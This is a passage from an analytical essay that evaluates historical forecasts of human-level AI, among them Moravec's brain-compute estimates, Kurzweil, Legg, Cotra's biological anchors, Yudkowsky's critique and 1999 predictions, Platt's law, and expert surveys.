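| 2010, lifetime anchor | 10²⁴ FLOP | largest AI training run | 2049 | about 2022 | AI spending grew |
| 2010, lifetime anchor | 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 days on the fastest supercomputer | 2017 | 2018 | little error |
| 2015, Grace | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | $100 an hour | 2019 | 2018 | little error |
| 2020, Cotra | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | up to 1% of GDP | 2047 | 2031–2035 | algorithms improved faster |

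### Errors in the hardware dates

Wrong assumptions about prices caused most of the hardware errors, making some dates too early and others too late. The date Moravec gave in 1977 was 13 years too early because his starting price was too low. In 1988 he underestimated how fast prices would fall, and the $1,000 machine arrived 13 years earlier than he predicted. Kurzweil overestimated how fast prices would fall. Given what a personal computer cost in 1995, his 2020 date required computing per dollar to double every ten or eleven months for 25 years. By 2001 he had moved the date to 2023, according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The later date still required a doubling about every 12 months.

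Some forecasts look more accurate than they were because budgets grew. Sandberg and Bostrom's date of 2019 was only three years too early, but the machine that reached 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2022 cost six times the $100 million they had assumed. At the rate supercomputer prices fell, $100 million would buy that speed in about 2027.

Later hardware forecasts were no more accurate than earlier ones. One of the most accurate long-range forecasts in the table is from 1978, and Moravec's 2009 revision was worse than the 1997 forecast it replaced. Grace's forecast was very accurate, but it was for only four years ahead.

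### Errors in the AI dates

The 1977 forecast was at least 36 years too early for AI under the loose definition. If Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain is right, prices account for 13 of those years and the forecast's low brain estimate for about 15, which leaves at least eight for software.

Software explains most of the delay for the large machines in the 1997 run. Supercomputers reached 10¹⁴ in 2005 and 10¹⁵ in 2008, so correcting the brain estimate explains three years of the delay and leaves at least 15 years to software. "Software" here also includes the computing that researchers needed to train their systems and the money to pay for it.

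The forecasts based on cheap machines did much better, partly because two errors cancelled. Allowing little or no time for software made their dates too early, while assuming a budget far below what AI companies later spent made them too late. Moravec's 2028 and 2020, Kurzweil's 2029 and Legg's 2025 are all within six years of the 2023 to 2026 range under the loose definition. That is a big improvement on 1977, but I'm not confident that the same errors would cancel again.

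### How much the budget alone moves the date

The choice of budget moves these dates more than Moravec's revision of his brain estimate does. His two budgets of 1988 gave dates 20 years apart with the same brain estimate and price trend. In the 1977 run, on the steady price trend, a billion-dollar machine matches the brain at once and a $1,000 machine does so 30 years later. In the 1997 run, a $1,000 machine matches the brain 17 years after the largest supercomputer does, if computing per dollar doubles every 18 months. Moravec raised his brain estimate 100-fold between 1977 and 1997, which moves a date by only ten years.

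The budget also explains part of the largest revision in the table. Moravec's date moved 43 years, from 1987 for a $1 million machine to 2030 for a $1,000 one. The 1977 essay's price forecast implied 2002 for a $1,000 machine, so 15 of those years come from choosing a cheaper computer. The other 28 come from better prices and a higher brain estimate.

For the 2010 training runs, the two budget rules give dates 32 years apart. About 19 of those years come from starting with much less computing. The other 13 come from assuming that AI training runs would keep growing more slowly than supercomputers.

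### Forecasts made by other means

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online list of forecasts, counts this as a prediction for 1985. It also lists the mathematician Irving John Good, who predicted, also in 1965, an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Simon was at least 38 years too early under the loose definition. He made no hardware calculation, but Moravec's 1977 forecast, which used one, was hardly more accurate.

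John McCarthy thought AI still lacked the necessary theory. Moravec recalled in 2004 that McCarthy had written in many essays that existing computers were sufficient and that AI needed some breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. In 1976, McCarthy himself said only that existing computers might be fast enough. Neither version includes a date, so neither can be judged early or late.

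His view suggests that waiting for faster computers wouldn't help much, and the history since 2012 counts against that. Researchers made new discoveries, but they also increased the computing used in training more than a millionfold. Even so, a clever enough program might have run on a PDP-10. Yudkowsky believes something similar, and imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. Nobody has written such a program, so the claim is untested.

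Some sceptics didn't expect such a machine at all. The best known was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued from 1965 onwards that human intelligence doesn't consist of following explicit rules. Luke Muehlhauser's review of early AI forecasts (Open Philanthropy, 2016) calls Dreyfus's critique the most substantive of the early years. Muehlhauser guessed that he would have found it persuasive at the time, though he couldn't be sure.

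Someone who followed Dreyfus would have been right to reject both Simon's date and Moravec's first one. Machines can now manage an open-ended range of intellectual tasks, so anyone who concluded that they never would was wrong. But these systems learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so they don't really refute Dreyfus's argument about rules.

Expert surveys gave much later dates than most brain-compute forecasters. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* lists several of their medians:

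| Survey | Median date for human-level AI |
|---|---|
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | 2056 |
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 2040 |
| Future of Humanity Institute conference, 2011 | 2050 |

AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions* found that then-recent surveys fairly reliably gave dates between 2040 and 2050. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers, with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task.

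Under the loose definition, Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg were at least a decade closer than the surveys. The surveys could still be right under the strict definition, and the 2024 question used a definition at least that strict. Moravec's date for machines that match people at everything, about 2048, is as late as the surveys' dates.

Part of the difference comes from who chose to publish a forecast. AI Impacts found that surveys give dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, probably because people with exciting forecasts are more likely to publish them. The median predicted date was 2031 among futurists who made public predictions before 2000, and 2033 among AGI researchers who made them from 2000 onwards. Brain-compute forecasts therefore look much less unusual when compared with other public predictions than with surveys.

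### Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate

In March 1999, long before he criticised other people's forecasts, the nineteen-year-old Yudkowsky wrote to a mailing list of technology enthusiasts that "the most realistic estimate" for a self-improving AI to surpass humanity was 2020. *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (den Otter, 1999) quotes the message at length. Yudkowsky also expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of survival. His most optimistic date for Elisson, his own AI project, was 2006.

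The surviving messages contain no estimate of the brain's computing power and no trend in computing prices. When another member, Lyle Burkhead, called the discussion bizarre, Yudkowsky (1999) replied under the same title that seeing reality clearly means accepting all the possibilities. Burkhead later objected that more transistors don't imply more intelligence. Yudkowsky treated this as a good question and replied that AI would have to improve itself in a runaway process, because reaching even human level would otherwise take "eight centuries of programming". The date therefore depended on how soon someone could write a program capable of such self-improvement.

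Yudkowsky assumed that the hardware would be ready, since he wrote in another message that AI could run on IBM's Blue Gene. But he didn't base his schedule on hardware. *The Plan to Singularity*, which he wrote in 1999 and 2000, proposed finishing by 2010, or preferably by 2005. He described these dates as the probable deadline for finishing before more destructive technologies arrived, not as the most likely dates.

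By October 2000 his new organisation, the Singularity Institute, expected its AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical forum post, quotes the announcement, which calls the date a guess that depends heavily on funding. The most likely year was now about a decade earlier than it had been eighteen months before, and the institute based it on its own AI design.

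In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky nevertheless groups his teenage forecast with Moravec's and Kurzweil's. He had read *Mind Children* at twelve, and it may well have influenced him. But his 1999 text reads like a project plan, so its failure is weak evidence about brain-compute forecasts. His date, 2020, happens to match the date Moravec had mentioned a year earlier, and both were too early.

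### Platt's law

Yudkowsky complains more broadly that forecasters always put AI about thirty years away. He attributes this rule to the writer Charles Platt and points out that Cotra's 2020 report, with its median of 2050, fits it exactly. He also says that Vinge cited the rule in 1993, but in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge credits Platt with a slightly different observation, that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years.

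AI Impacts' dataset of 65 public predictions is the best available test of the law. The median prediction put AI 30 years away, which fits the law. If the law holds, that distance should also stay the same over time. The correlation between when people made a prediction and how far ahead they looked is 0.13, which is hard to tell from zero in a sample this small.

This support is weaker than it sounds, because most of the predictions date from within twenty years of each other, and the few that put AI centuries away could easily hide a drift of ten years. The six predictions from before 1980 also break the pattern, since all of them were for less than 30 years ahead. The probability of that happening by chance is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. Good's 35 years and Turing's 50 would have been too long to fit that early pattern.

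The number thirty depends on how the data are read. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found evidence in an earlier version of the data, with 95 predictions, that people put AI 15 to 25 years away. They reduced each statement to a single year. When a forecaster gave a range, for example, they used its midpoint, according to *AI timeline prediction data*. AI Impacts thought this could mislead, since someone who says "in about 100 years" and someone who says "within about 100 years" probably don't mean dates 50 years apart.

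Matthew Barnett drew Platt's line on AI Impacts' graph in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay and judged Platt's law "pretty much empirically validated", at least by the standards of a half-joke. Karnofsky disagreed in his reply to Yudkowsky. He thought a line fitted to the points wouldn't be particularly close to Platt's and would have predicted a longer wait than Cotra's. Alexander thinks the law looks good by eye, but reports Karnofsky's objection that judging by eye leaves out the outliers.

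They can both be right. In AI Impacts' data the median date is 2033 or 2037, depending on how one interprets the statements, but a few extreme predictions raise the mean to 2067. An ordinary fitted line follows the mean, so those predictions pull it towards later dates. Platt's law describes the typical forecast fairly well but the mean poorly.

None of this shows whether individual forecasters keep postponing their dates. AI Impacts even removed repeat predictions that the same person made less than ten years apart. Several people in this history forecast more than once, which allows a more direct check. If they followed Platt's law, both distances in the table would be about 30 years.

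| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | Years ahead | Later forecast | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec ($1,000 hardware) | 2030, in 1988 | 42 | 2029–2039, in 2009 | 20–30 |
| Kurzweil | 2029, in 1999 | 30 | 2029, in 2013 | 16 |
| Legg | 2025, in about 1999 | 26 | 2025, in 2009 | 16 |
| Cotra | 2050, in 2020 | 30 | 2040, in 2022 | 18 |
| Kokotajlo | 2070, in 2018 | 52 | about 2030, in about 2020 | 10 |

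Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg mostly kept their dates over time. Moravec's hardware date moved by at most nine years in 21 years, even though he changed his brain estimate and his price trend. But he postponed AI by about 40 years in his first revision, between 1977 and 1988.

Cotra and Kokotajlo both moved their dates earlier. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* attributes Cotra's change to developments in AI, though she gave more weight to further thought and conversation. Eli Lifland reports Kokotajlo's 2070 date in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo got his later figure by putting his own inputs into Cotra's spreadsheet.

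Platt's law fits people's first forecasts somewhat better. Kurzweil and Cotra both first put AI 30 years away, and Vinge's speech opened with the same number. In 2021 Yudkowsky predicted that two years before the end of the world, someone would still be publishing a biological estimate that put AI 30 years away. Forecasts from recent models have been getting shorter. Barnett's model, which extrapolates training loss, gave a median of about 2033 in early 2025, eight years ahead.

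## The argument that the method could not have given a date, and the replies

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that Moravec's calculation could not have given a date for human-level AI even if Moravec had been exactly right about computers and the brain. His case doesn't depend on the missed dates, because he would have called it a coincidence if AI had arrived in 2010.

### Three factors and one graph

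In Yudkowsky's account, the arrival date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing it takes to build AI with a given amount of knowledge. Only the first has a usable graph. Call the available computing H(t), the state of knowledge K(t), and the computing required at that state of knowledge R(K(t)). AI becomes possible in the first year when

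H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Moravec used his estimate of the brain's computing power in place of R(K(t)). That assumes people will know how to build AI once they have a computer as fast as a brain, and that they won't build it on a slower one.

Knowledge rarely disappears, so the computing power AI requires falls while hardware improves, and hardware should eventually be good enough. Yudkowsky accepts this as a reason to expect AI someday. He illustrates why it gives no date with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if we knew the law was true, we couldn't work out when the danger would become acute, because we don't know the minimum IQ today.

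Cotra's approach was to estimate the missing parts. Suppose available computing starts at H₀ and doubles every T years, while the requirement starts at R₀ and halves every S years. They meet after

t = log₂(R₀ / H₀) / (1/T + 1/S)

years. If T is 18 months and S is two years, each factor of ten in R₀ moves the date by just under three years. The lifetime total of 10²⁴ FLOP and the evolutionary total of 10⁴¹ are 17 factors of ten apart, which comes to 48 years. Yudkowsky says that ignorance of any one factor is enough to invalidate the whole prediction. That seems too strong, since here it leaves a range of dates, though the range is nearly half a century wide.

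The formula also assumes that the requirement falls steadily. Yudkowsky's GPT-2 and Go tests suggest that it can fall suddenly when someone finds a new kind of method. Researchers can now measure algorithmic progress, which nobody was doing for AI training in 1988. This gives them some idea how fast the requirement falls, but they still don't know how high it is.

### The brain's 20 watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Yudkowsky points out that this was no reason to expect AI once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He thinks they use computation in equally different ways, and that comparing them by computation looks more sensible only because we know so little about how a brain computes or how the first AI would.

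Alexander makes the same point with a parody in *Biological Anchors*. A Victorian scientist notices that the moon travels through space and concludes that ships will do so once they are as big as the moon. The largest ship of 1858 was about 200 metres long, and the scientist puts the moon's diameter at 350 kilometres, a tenth of the true figure. If ships double in length every 18 years, they reach that size after 10.8 doublings and space travel begins in 2052, which is also Cotra's median. Alexander admits that he fudged the numbers to match it.

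Karnofsky replies, in a passage Alexander quotes, that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved systematically as it used more power and no better measure were available. AI would also have to have shown insect-like abilities at around the power an insect uses, and to be only now approaching the power of a human brain. Computing comes much closer to meeting these conditions than power does.

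Unlike a ship's length, computing can also substitute for knowledge. Someone with unlimited computing and no understanding of intelligence could in principle produce it by rerunning evolution, or play Go by searching every possible game.

This is a good answer to the charge that computing is an arbitrary thing to measure, but it gives less support for using the brain's computing as the amount needed. AI could improve steadily with computing and still reach human level at a thousandth of the brain's figure or a thousand times it. The ratios in Christiano's table comparing natural systems with engineered ones, which Cotra used, span five orders of magnitude. Alexander points out that these ratios also change over time, since solar power was several orders of magnitude further behind nature a few decades ago.

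### Choosing the trend afterwards

Yudkowsky distrusts anyone who looks back and says that AI arrived on trend. He compares them to someone who claims that a coin always comes up heads on certain occasions and gets to argue about which occasions count. He was following the subject at the time and doesn't recall people predicting what AI would look like in 2020.

Hindsight is a serious problem for the reconstructed 2010 training runs, but less of one for published forecasts. Moravec had chosen his brain estimate, price trend and budget by 1988, and Legg wrote down his prediction of 2025 in 2009. But hindsight still affects which forecasters we remember. AI Impacts' dataset has 65 public predictions, so some were bound to be close to the right year.

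Yudkowsky suggests a way to tell skill from luck. Someone whose model is good enough to predict AI's arrival decades ahead should also be able to make bold predictions about the next few years. Legg made such a prediction in 2009, when he guessed that machine learning would produce powerful generative models within ten years.

Moravec's record is more mixed. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the imaginary Moravec argues that engineers with as much computing as evolution needed should be able to work out how to use it. Yudkowsky replies that the supercomputers of 1988 should then have been better at matching the vision and agility of spiders. On the real Moravec's scale, a robot with 100 MIPS had about the mental power of a housefly. In the 1998 discussion with Hanson and others, he said that mobile robots couldn't reliably cross a room in the 1980s but now drove cross-country, still with insect-like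 computing. He expected them to perceive and move like lizards by 2010. In 2004 he credited a new self-navigating vehicle with about the brainpower of a guppy, but he was describing its computer, not its ability to get around.

A housefly can do a great deal besides follow a road, though, so the driving robots don't show that his scale was right.

### Why a forecaster in 1988 left out training

The imaginary Open Philanthropy in the dialogue thinks Moravec should obviously have counted the computing needed to train a brain-like system, and suggests that he had a motive for missing this.

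Yudkowsky defends Moravec on this point. He argues that AI programs in 1988 did most of their computing when someone ran them, so a forecaster had little reason to think that learning would take thousands or billions of times as much computing as running the program. In 1999, Yudkowsky himself expected AI to need to learn a lot, but he thought it would learn while thinking rather than in a separate phase beforehand.

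By 1997 there was more reason to ask about training. Moravec described how programs for reading printed text had changed as computers got faster. At 10 MIPS, programmers built the detectors for parts of letters by hand. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the newest programs learned entirely from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recognition program from his university, had learned from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers.

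Adding a human lifetime of learning would not have been enough to correct the early dates, though. A computer a hundred times as fast as Moravec's brain estimate could perform a lifetime's 10²³ operations in about four months, and supercomputers reached that speed in 2011. Including learning moves his supercomputer date from 2005 to 2011, still 12 years before AI met even the loose definition of human-level. A forecaster would also have had to know how much more data neural networks need than people do.

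Yudkowsky argues that Moravec couldn't have known that AI developers would start using their computing power for training, and that Cotra couldn't know what they would use it for next. Around 2006, someone online had already estimated that evolution took about 10⁴³ operations to produce a brain. Yudkowsky says he thought the figure was ridiculous at the time. He was confident that some method would beat blind evolution, but he didn't foresee which one.

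Nothing has replaced deep learning so far. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander doesn't think the 2024 shift to models that compute for longer before answering was a big enough change to count as a replacement.

### Soft upper bounds

Karnofsky agrees with many of the criticisms. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he writes that Cotra's model assumes someone will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error, which almost certainly won't happen, and that computing is the only major obstacle, which it probably isn't. He contrasts it with climate models, whose builders try to include every major influence on temperature.

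Karnofsky uses the model to judge which dates would be surprising. Cotra projects that by 2060 someone could afford nearly any training run that anyone has thought necessary. Researchers would also have had 40 years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky would therefore be at least mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then. He would normally translate mild surprise into a probability of 60 to 65%, but he lowers it to 50% because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof.

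We can use the older forecasts to test the idea of a soft upper bound. The table counts the years from when the fastest supercomputer reached each brain estimate to 2023, the earliest date for AI under the loose definition.

| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Fastest supercomputer reached it | Minimum wait for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2002 | 21 years |
| 10¹⁴ | 2005 | 18 years |
| 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 15 years |
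| 10¹⁶ | 2011 | 12 years |
| 10¹⁷ | 2018 | 5 years |
| 10¹⁸ | 2022 | 1 year |

All of these run-time anchors fail as upper bounds, most by more than a decade, because having a fast enough computer doesn't give anyone a way to produce the program.

The dates for cheap machines hold up better, though partly because their errors happened to cancel.

Karnofsky was defending training anchors, which at least describe a way of producing AI. The plain lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ FLOP gives a fairly accurate date. A supercomputer could have done that much computation in 100 days from 2018, which is five years too early, and an AI company did that much in about 2022. AI that met the loose definition arrived long before anyone could afford the compute for the larger anchors, which is consistent with their being upper bounds. But Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, and nobody can say yet whether it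 will arrive before that much compute is affordable.

Yudkowsky objects that an upper bound holds only if the expensive route works. If a brain-sized network stops improving partway through its training, it doesn't matter when someone can afford one. Karnofsky didn't expect GPT-3's exact design to be enough, but he thought that one not too different, with decades of further innovation, probably would be. They disagree about how neural networks behave at a large scale, which can't be determined from the brain estimate.

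Even a correct upper bound may not be very informative, since a 50% chance by 2060 is compatible with AI arriving in 2030 or in 2090. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought the bounds were useful mainly for persuading people who did not expect AI before 2100, because they often assume that AI will need at least as much computing as the anchors require.

### Better than what?

Christiano's main complaint about Yudkowsky's essay was that it didn't name an alternative method. He argued that saying a forecasting method doesn't work requires comparing it with whatever people would use instead. It seemed to him that forecasts like Moravec's had done relatively well.

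Oliver Habryka replied that a criticism can be valid even if the critic doesn't offer a complete alternative. He said the good forecasters he had talked to did complicated things they couldn't easily explain. Christiano accepted that, but said a subtitle like "The Trick That Never Works" is a claim about a track record and needs evidence from that record.

On the loose definition, the record supports Christiano. Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg all gave dates at least a decade closer than those from the expert surveys. The dates Yudkowsky gave in 1999 and 2000, which he based on plans for writing the software, were too early. That doesn't show that the brain estimates made the other forecasts more accurate. Kurzweil's estimate was 200 times Moravec's, and Legg had been giving the same date for ten years before he set out his reasons. Three people who mostly expected steady progress in computing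 might have picked similar dates without an estimate of the brain's computing power.

Karnofsky compared Moravec's forecast with a different alternative, the common attitude that AI is nowhere close and can be ignored. He took Moravec's 1988 forecast to mean 2010 to 2020, while he expected transformative AI in about 2060. Even so, he thought Moravec had done impressively well for someone forecasting a technology decades ahead with no plan for building it. On the loose definition, Moravec's range now looks 3 to 16 years too early, so Karnofsky's argument is stronger than when he made it. This is an easy test, though, because even Herbert Simon's forecast of 1985 beat the view that nothing would happen.

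Instead of forecasting dates, Yudkowsky suggests adopting plans that work with two years' warning or less. He points out that two years before the first aeroplane and the first nuclear weapon, people were still saying that such things were fifty years off. His advice contains no year, so nobody can score it against Moravec's forecast. In 2021 Yudkowsky declined to name a median, though he acknowledged that he behaved like someone whose median was well before 2050. He had also given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

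### Computing power or researchers

Carl Shulman, who had questioned Legg's range in 2009, defended forecasters' attention to hardware. He argued that progress in AI comes from computing, research labour and time, and that computing should get most of the modelling effort because it had grown by many orders of magnitude and labour by only a few. He also attributed many software advances to better hardware, because more computing lets researchers run more experiments and develop methods that only work at a large scale.

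Vanessa Kosoy objected that slow growth in labour doesn't mean slow growth in knowledge. If the same number of researchers keep working, they keep making discoveries. Labour determines how fast algorithms improve, so a constant labour force can still produce large changes. The forecaster is left with the original problem of predicting when

capability(algorithms(t), computing(t))

reaches the human level, and can't ignore the first input just because the number of researchers hardly changed.

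Shulman agreed that if labour and computing had grown in step, we couldn't tell from their growth alone which mattered more. He pointed to other evidence, including experiments that ran old software on new hardware, and the effects of sudden changes such as the arrival of graphics chips that could do general computing. He thought this evidence mostly showed that hardware contributed more than software.

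Epoch AI's later figures put the contributions of computing and algorithms much closer together. Training compute grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so computing accounts for about 54% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Its share would be higher if we followed Shulman and credited hardware with the gains from methods that depend on it. For example, the advantage of transformers over older networks grows with the amount of computing.

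Shulman's advice about modelling effort looks worse, because Cotra's largest error came from algorithmic progress, the input she had studied least. Forecasters should probably work hardest on the input they know least about, even if another has grown more. But Shulman also concluded from the growth in spending on computing that forecasts should concentrate their probability in the next decade or so. He wrote that in 2021, and on the loose definition AI arrived within five years.

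### Testing Yudkowsky's rule

Yudkowsky is confident that a mind can be built with less computing than a brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than about 200 times a second, so a brain must do many things at once. A chip can do billions of steps one after another, and a fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one more easily than the reverse. Transistors are also more precise than synapses. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times the theoretical minimum energy for its computation.

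A commenter disputed the last point, arguing that cells copy DNA at close to the minimum energy and that fast, reliable computing needs more energy than the usual figure for that minimum. Another replied that this argument was about energy, while the question was how many operations intelligence needs.

If brain-compute estimates are always too high, someone applying Yudkowsky's rule in 1988 should have told Moravec to expect AI before 2010. Moravec's forecast was already too early on Yudkowsky's reading, so this advice would have made it worse. Yudkowsky raises this objection through an imaginary Open Philanthropy speaker and answers that it is "not a critique I give zero weight." He recalls that he did talk this way as a teenager, and owned a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005".

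Yudkowsky's best defence is to distinguish the least computing that could ever be enough from the amount people would need with what they knew at the time. The minimum can be far below the estimate of the brain's computing power even when the amount people would need is far above it. In 1988 this would have let him argue that Moravec's number was too high as a minimum and useless for predicting a date.

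The same distinction makes it harder for Yudkowsky to say that Cotra's dates were too late. The minimum doesn't help there either, so he needs some idea of how quickly knowledge will improve, which he says nobody can graph. The imaginary Open Philanthropy objects that if its brain-sized network might not work at all, he can't also be sure that its date is too late. Yudkowsky admits "there's some justice to that" and separates two claims, that the biological estimate tells us very little and that his own view of AI suggests an earlier date.

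He also offers a rough argument for those who insist on using biology. He places the computation needed to build AI on a scale from the amount evolution used, about 10⁴³ operations, down to the amount needed to run one brain. In 1960 people knew so little that they might have needed the full evolutionary amount. Gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly making small changes that reduce its errors, lowered the estimate by ten orders of magnitude. More knowledge should lower it further.

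Yudkowsky thought Cotra's dates were too late. Alexander noted in 2022 that this was the harder side to argue, because earlier forecasters like Moravec had erred by expecting AI too soon. In 2026 he judged that Yudkowsky's reasoning had been "basically on the mark". Yudkowsky had argued that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better before the 2050s, and the first seems to be happening. That strongly supports his view of Cotra's dates. It gives less support to his view that nobody could have got a useful date by extrapolating computing power, since deep learning succeeded largely by using more of it.

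### The guess about GPT models

In 2021 Yudkowsky made one testable prediction about large networks. He suspected that the exact GPT architecture, scaled up to the size Cotra calculated for a human brain and trained with the techniques of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He wrote that it would behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". GPT-4 didn't exist yet, so he meant the next step up from GPT-3.

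Nobody has run that experiment, so the guess, taken literally, is untested. The dialogue gives the brain-sized network 300 trillion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as GPT-3, and developers have since changed both the architecture and the training.

It was wrong as a prediction about where this line of research was heading. By December 2026, AI systems were far more capable than GPT-4 and were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century. Their developers were still training large neural networks by gradient descent.

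The long pause in OpenAI's pretraining progress after GPT-4 gives Yudkowsky some support. Someone who had relied only on making GPT-3 bigger might have concluded he was right. But progress resumed in 2026, so it seems to have been delayed rather than to have reached a limit.

Yudkowsky had been surprised in this way before. He writes in the same essay that when AlphaGo, GPT-2 and GPT-3 appeared, he realized he had partly forgotten that his earlier claims about AI's abilities were only lower bounds. He also allowed that AI might arrive in 2025 by a route some researchers already knew, which would make Cotra's forecast wrong too, and this possibility turned out to be closer to what happened than his guess about GPT.

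### Wrong dates and overconfident ones

Yudkowsky criticizes forecasters both for getting dates wrong and for being too sure of them. If a forecast gives only a single year, with no range or probability, we can tell whether it was wrong but not how confident the forecaster was. Yudkowsky points out that in 1999 almost nobody attached probabilities to such forecasts. Several forecasters did, however, give ranges or conditions.

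| Forecaster | Range or condition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | hardware dates hold if prices keep falling at the same rate | prices fell faster |
| Vinge, 1993 | surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 | open until 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | cheap hardware in the 2020s "at the present rate" | about right |
| Legg, 2009 | 90% between 2018 and 2036 | inside the range on the loose definition; strict definition open |
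| Cotra, 2020 | 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052, almost 80% by 2100 | open |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060, two-thirds by 2100 | open |

Moravec's conditions were mostly about hardware. He also thought his brain estimate could be too high or too low, though he didn't say by how much. The retina has to be thin and transparent, so evolution might have packed more computing into it than into ordinary brain tissue, which would make his figure too high. If the same constraint instead limited the retina's computing, his figure would be too low.

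Moravec gave different dates for AI itself. In the 1998 discussion he wrote of working towards AI "around 2020", and hoped that a large commercial robot industry would soon pay for much of the development. According to a profile quoted by Elon University, he expected robots as smart as people by 2040. In *Rise of the Robots* he wrote that machines running 100 trillion instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, although he expected cheap hardware of that speed in the 2020s. These dates span 30 years, perhaps because he was quite unsure or because he was describing different milestones. He never gave odds, so nobody can check whether he was overconfident.

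Legg did give odds, and his range contains the years when AI met the loose definition. Shulman's objection still stands, because one successful forecast can't show that a 90% range was justified. Cotra's range was much wider, but she still gave too little weight to early dates.

Widening a range isn't always the answer. In the dialogue, a character called Humbali argues that anyone who might be wrong should spread out their probabilities and therefore expect AI later. Yudkowsky replies with a forecaster whose median is 50,000 years away. If the chance of AI is the same every year, that median implies a probability of

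1 − 2^(−1,000/50,000) ≈ 1.4%

that AI arrives in the next thousand years. The forecaster is almost 99% sure that ten centuries of research will fail, which is hardly a modest position.

Yudkowsky would have told Moravec in 1988 that the brain estimate had no bearing on the date, and that a wide range around 2010 would not fix that. He thinks the right answer at the time was "I don't know," but he accepts that people reveal rough probabilities by how they plan. Someone choosing a career in 1988 still had to judge whether AI was likely to arrive before they retired.
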